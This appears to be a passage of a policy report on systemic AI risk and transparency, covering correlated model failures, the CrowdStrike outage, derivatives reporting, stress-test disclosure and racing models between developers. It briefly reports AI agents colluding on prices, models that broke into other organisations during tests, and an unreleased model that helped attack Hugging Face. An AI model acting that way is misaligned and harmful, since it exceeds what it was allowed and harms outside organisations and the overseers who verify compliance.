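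Insurers have particular trouble with this kind of risk because they rely on their customers not all claiming at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports a remark by an executive at the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price an AI provider's failure that hits many customers together. If insurers refuse to cover such failures, firms that depend on the same model will bear the losses themselves.

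### Agents that react to one another

Agents can cause harm together even if each one works as its owner intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two delivery agents trying to avoid a collision may both swerve the same way. Agents with opposing goals may escalate a dispute. Sellers' agents may keep prices high without anyone telling them to, a concern in one of the paper's case studies, on German petrol stations.

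In financial markets, agents' reactions can amplify an error. One fund's agent might misread an announcement and sell shares, causing the price to fall. Other agents built on similar models may treat the fall as bad news and sell too, which lowers the price further. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in such markets. It argues that earlier research on monoculture looked at single decisions and so missed how errors compound when agents keep responding to a market they have all changed.

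In this example, each agent's log would show a sensible response to a falling price. An auditor who examined the funds one by one might find nothing wrong. Someone with access to all the logs could see the pattern, but would need to see it quickly and have the authority to halt trading.

Publishing more can also make collusion easier. A seller's agent can match its rivals' prices only if it can observe them, so a public feed of live prices helps agents as well as shoppers.

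### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside a computer's operating system to watch for attacks. Windows machines that received the update crashed and kept restarting. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* cites Microsoft's estimate that it had reached about 8.5 million devices by then. Television stations went off air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown*.

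The hospitals and airlines that had bought CrowdStrike's software knew they were using it, but the failure still spread faster than anyone could warn them. Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

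The affected devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran important services, so a map of market share might have been falsely reassuring. To judge the danger, a regulator would have needed to know what each machine did and whether the work could continue without it.

CrowdStrike published a preliminary explanation within a week and a full technical analysis on 6 August. Those documents can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but they came too late to prevent the cancelled appointments. Sending the update to a small group first would have prevented more harm. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

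AI companies can change a hosted model for all their customers at once, so gradual updates make sense for them too. Unlike CrowdStrike, they can restore the old version remotely, but they can't reverse decisions customers have already made with the faulty version.

### Derivatives reporting after 2008

Finance has used transparency to try to limit systemic risk for longer than any other industry. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 group of large economies called for firms to report trades in over-the-counter derivatives, which are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. Regulators hoped to spot dangerous debts and bets that could cause another crisis.

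By 2017 the reporting rules were mostly in force across the main financial centres, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB reports on reforms to OTC derivatives markets* (2017). But the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, found that poor access, missing information and errors made the data less useful, as FX Markets' *FSB finds fault with derivatives trade reporting* reports.

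Archegos, an American firm that invested one family's money, collapsed in March 2021. It had used derivatives to make huge bets on a few shares. When the prices fell, it couldn't pay its banks, and some of them lost heavily. The European regulator ESMA later found in *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) that it could trace the build-up of these bets in data that European banks had already reported. The face value of the reported contracts had risen by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March.

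But ESMA published this analysis more than a year after the collapse. American rules that would have made Archegos's trades reportable weren't yet in force. British banks, which had handled most of the trades, stopped reporting to the EU system in early 2021. According to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, only supervisors could see the figures for individual firms. The banks lending to Archegos, which had the strongest reason to stop, couldn't see how much it had borrowed elsewhere.

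ISDA's *Hidden in Plain Sight?* (2023) argues that regulators already receive much of the information they need but struggle to clean, combine and share it. ISDA represents the derivatives industry and has an interest in saying that existing rules are enough, but its examples are still useful. When American officials analysed one set of reports, they had to leave out 28% of the underlying securities because they couldn't match them to a standard identifier. Officials also need to know which companies own which, because a firm may trade through several subsidiaries.

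### Published stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. In 2013 the US Federal Reserve tested 18 large banking groups against a scenario in which unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half. It published each group's projected losses and capital, the money available to absorb those losses. It expected groups that fell short to raise more capital or pay less to their shareholders.

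Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, think that publication makes the financial system more stable overall. Investors can avoid risky banks, and the public can judge whether the supervisors are doing their job. But they identify four costs:

- Banks insure each other against bad luck by lending to one another, and may stop if they learn who is weak.
- Managers may choose investments that pass the test even if those investments are worse in the long run.
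- Creditors may overreact to a bad result and all withdraw their money.
- Traders may do less research of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra also warn of "model monoculture". If banks know exactly how the supervisor's model works, they may copy it instead of developing their own, and then all miss the same danger. Goldstein and Sapra recommend keeping the full model secret, publishing results for the banking system as a whole where possible, and announcing any bad news together with a credible remedy.

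Others want fuller disclosure. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' stress test results. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure is the main purpose of such a test and that secrecy risks instability. Their argument is strongest in a crisis, when investors who can't tell sound banks from weak ones may abandon them all.

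### When everyone hears the same warning

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) formalises the fear that creditors will overreact. In its model, people want their decisions to fit the facts and to match what others do. Each person has some private information, and everyone sees the same public announcement. The announcement helps them predict both the facts and each other's behaviour, so they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

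Let α be the precision of the announcement and β the precision of each person's private information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. Let r be the weight people put on matching others. They give the announcement a weight of α / (α + (1 − r)β). If the two sources are equally precise and r is 0.75, the announcement gets a weight of 80% instead of the 50% that would give the most accurate estimate.

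The average harm from people's mistakes is (α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)². With r still at 0.75, and the harm without any announcement set at 1, the results are:

| Precision of the announcement relative to private information | Average harm |
|---|---|
| No announcement | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 1.33 |
| One-half | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.68 |

An announcement helps if it is fairly accurate but makes matters worse if it is vague. In general, a small gain in public precision does harm only if α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, which is never more than one-eighth of β. The economist Lars Svensson concluded in a 2005 reply to Morris and Shin that their result favours transparency except in very special circumstances. The formula supports his conclusion, since official information is seldom less than one-eighth as precise as private knowledge.

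People do react to publicity itself, though. Goldstein and Sapra describe a study of Argentina's credit register, which in 1998 began to share lenders' assessments of 540,000 smaller borrowers. Lenders who already had bad news about a borrower reduced their lending after the change was announced, although they had learned nothing new about that borrower. They presumably expected other lenders to pull out once the news was public.

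A warning about an AI model could have a similar effect. Suppose one model serves 60% of hospitals, a second serves 25% and a third serves 15%. If officials announce a suspected fault in the first and all its users switch to the second, demand for the second rises to 3.4 times its previous level. It may fail under the load, and even if it doesn't, 85% of hospitals will now depend on it. Officials could reduce this danger by stating how serious the fault is, which tasks it affects and what hospitals should do in the meantime.

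### Which lessons from finance apply to AI

Some researchers already treat shared AI models as a financial risk. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* cites the FSB's concern that firms depend on outside suppliers and all respond in the same way. It suggests measuring how much a shared model contributes by comparing its predictions with those of separately trained models on the same insurance data. Regulators could use this method in other industries, and they would learn more from it than from counting each model's customers.

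Experience with derivatives suggests that officials who want to map dependence on AI will need standard identifiers for models and their owners, people who can analyse the reports quickly, and agreements to share data across borders. They should have these in place before they collect millions of records. They could also warn the firms at risk, which financial supervisors couldn't do for Archegos's banks.

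The advice to announce bad news with a remedy applies here too, and resembles preparing a patch before publishing a software flaw. The case for keeping the test secret is also strong, since AI developers, like banks, can prepare for a test if they know what it contains.

The fear that disclosure will cause a run applies less well to AI than to banks. A sound bank can fail because its creditors believe it will, so withholding bad news can sometimes save it. A faulty model gives wrong answers whether or not its users trust it, so withholding news of the fault is worthwhile only until a repair or a fallback is ready.

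A shared model is also easier to repair than the finances of 18 banks in one respect, because a single update can correct it. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that a change to a shared model could lead several insurers to revise their reserves or coverage at the same time, so even a good correction can cause sudden shifts.

The greatest difference is what officials can do with the information. A bank's capital can absorb losses from many causes, including ones that no stress test covered, and supervisors can press a weak bank to hold more capital. The nearest equivalent for a hospital is having enough trained staff to work without the model, and SB 53 does not give California the power to require this.

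## What transparency does to competition between developers

When a company publishes its test results, rival developers read them too. A company that learns a competitor is about to overtake it may shorten its safety tests to stay ahead. Openness about progress could therefore make AI more dangerous even if no attacker learns anything from it. Supporters of transparency reply that companies will never agree to slow down if they can't check on each other.

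### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

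A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If μ, the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety, is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping.

If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows even its own capability, both take every precaution. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%, but would then have a 1% chance of disaster if it won, which cancels the gain.

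If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. A weak team will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes risks, while a strong team can take more precautions and still have a good chance of winning.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, and the team with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins. The laggard gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will drop every precaution for even a small chance of winning, which leaves its score at 1.2. The leader can't raise its own safety above 0.3 without falling behind, and at that level the chance of disaster is 70%.

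The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing about a rival makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. In this example, close races are common enough that this knowledge raises the average danger.

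With less enmity, the average risk can be lower when teams know each other's capabilities. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. The number of teams can also affect the risk more than what they know. With five teams, and e and μ as in the table, the risk is 60% if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and about 67% whether they know only their own or everyone's.

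The safest row of the table, in which developers don't know their own capability, is no longer an option. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that researchers were in that position, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Today companies sell their models, and anyone can compare them. The main things companies can still hide from each other are their unreleased systems and their plans.

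### When the laggard can get lucky

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a race between two states in which the one behind can still win by luck. The chance that the state ahead wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the state ahead wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

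Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6.

Public knowledge of states' capabilities does most of its harm when they are nearly tied. When luck plays little part in the race, a state that is barely ahead can secure victory by cutting its precautions a little, and its rival is tempted to do the same. If luck plays a larger part, the same cut hardly changes the odds, so both states quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour less, because they can't tell whether the race is close.

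So publicity about progress should help early in the race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and do harm near the end. It is unclear which stage AI is in. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, as most frontier models are. But nobody knows how far the companies are from a system that would settle the race, or whether such a system is possible.

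The historical evidence on whether transparency slows a race is suggestive at best, and it points both ways. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. But the public launch of Sputnik pushed the Americans to revive a delayed satellite programme, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

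Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, and they mostly infer risk from speed, without records of the precautions each side took. The missile scare resulted partly from secrecy and partly from false boasts by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

The history of the atomic bomb gives mixed evidence on whether developers slow down when they learn that a rival is not a threat. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Such knowledge may not slow a project that already has money and momentum.

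In the basic version of both theories, only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI poorly, because models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions count. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own but gets only part of the benefit. Safety can fall by half if the two sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its capability.

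### Sharing science, capabilities and safety methods

Sharing methods with a rival is different from telling it how far ahead you are, because shared methods can raise the rival's capability. In the earlier example, if shared research raises the laggard's capability from 1.2 to 1.4, the most safety the leader can choose without falling behind drops from 0.3 to 0.1. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of states, finds another reason for caution, which is that a moderately hostile laggard will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

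Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes a similar argument without the mathematics. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race gets closer. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A leader less than six months ahead can't finish it without being overtaken, and a narrow lead also rules out mechanisms that make the system much slower.

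Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A company that paused for six months, the figure he uses only as an illustration, might therefore find that anyone could download a model as good as its own.

Bostrom reaches a different verdict on each kind of openness:

| What developers share | Benefit | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
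| Science and code | Makes it less likely that a small group monopolises AI | Brings rivals closer and leaves less time for safety |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Lets governments and the public prepare | May intensify the race |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Lets rivals adopt them and outsiders improve them | Little harm, if they reveal little else |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust | May reduce the pressure to cut corners |

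The case for openness is strongest for safety methods. Bostrom suspects that developers can fool themselves about their systems' safety more easily than about their abilities, because they get constant feedback on what the systems can do. Outsiders may correct that bias. But it is hard to share safety methods without helping rivals compete, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

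Bostrom also thinks openness about science does less harm early on, since the information will probably have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. A developer could publish at first and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise would be valuable, because companies that expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to race. Bostrom suggests that companies could own shares in each other or set up joint ventures.

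When he wrote, most leading developers published much of their research, and the stage he worried about seemed further away. The argument for early openness has therefore weakened, but his argument about safety methods doesn't depend on timing.

### Why an agreement to slow down needs checking

The racing theories leave out agreements, although both sides would often gain from one. If two equally capable developers with an enmity of 1 promise each other to take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one secretly cuts its safety to 0.6, it is certain to win and has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, so it can expect 0.6. But if the other finds out in time and makes the same cut, their chances of winning are equal again and each can expect only 0.3.

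Cheating therefore benefits a developer only if it stays secret. With these figures, both developers keep their promise as long as each has more than a one-in-three chance of catching the other in time.

Each developer needs to know whether its rival is keeping its precautions, not how the rival's models work or how good they are. An independent evaluator could check this and report only whether the company had complied. That answers much, but not all, of the objection from the racing theories. If the agreement limits how capable a model may become, rivals who learn that a company has reached the limit also learn how far it has got.

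The 2026 proposals rely on this kind of checking. On 4 September the three state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate and third parties would verify. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the legislators presented it as an addition to government action, because AI was likely to move faster than legislation.

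Eight days later, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) first embedding evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

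The companies' promises determine what the evaluators would have to see. A promise to delay releasing models is the easiest to check, since customers would notice a breach. Elon Musk preferred something like this. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a delay would do little to prevent harm from models still being tested, such as the unreleased one that helped attack Hugging Face.

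A limit on training would cover such models, but evaluators would need records of all the company's computing power to be sure it wasn't hiding a training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought audits that could rule this out were very difficult at best.

A limit on using AI to build better AI would be harder still to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that develops its own successors. Evaluators would have to see how much work researchers hand over to models, and someone would have to decide how much to allow. METR has already found Anthropic's evidence on the risks of automating research inadequate, so even a cooperative company may struggle to prove that it complies.

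Verification is hardest between hostile countries. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that rivals might keep out of self-interest, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This gives the laggard a reason not to cheat, but the leader still has to detect any cheating. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft of models, which would leave the United States with less to offer in such a bargain.

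Antitrust law already makes American companies wary of sharing threat information, and it is also an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss joint limits.

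The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. The objection is serious because a cartel, like a pacing agreement, needs a way to catch members who cheat. Evaluators who report only on safety would be less useful to a cartel than direct exchanges between companies about their plans. A law would also carry less of this risk than a private pact, and it would bind companies that refused to join a pact.

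### How well the theories fit AI companies

Both racing theories assume that safety always reduces performance. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* objected that developers need some safety to make AI that works in the real world. This is true of faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting files, but less true of rare and catastrophic failures, which a company might not discover until after it has won customers.

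No one has shown that an AI company cut its precautions because it saw a rival's progress, or that secrecy made one more careful. But companies have visibly copied each other's safety promises. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, though neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

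Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says he has seen it in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the strategy, but visible safety work could plausibly have this benefit, which the racing theories leave out.

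It is easier for a developer to copy a rival's promise than to keep it, however, as OpenAI's limits on its evaluators' access show. Zvi adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own push to build more powerful models encourages others to race. Rivals can see Anthropic's progress as well as its precautions, and may respond to both.

OpenAI's behaviour after the July attack is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory. It paused reinforcement learning and slowed its wider development, according to Holland & Knight, without waiting for its competitors to agree. But it did so after a public accident and under heavy scrutiny. A pause of a few weeks also sets a developer back much less than the six months in Bostrom's example.

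The racing theories also assume that companies race only once. AI companies have so far competed in many rounds, and a company that loses one can win the next. That gives them reason to keep their promises, since others may refuse to cooperate with a company that cheated in an earlier round. If they come to believe that AI will soon build its own successors, they may treat the next round as the last, and a reputation for keeping promises would then matter much less to them.
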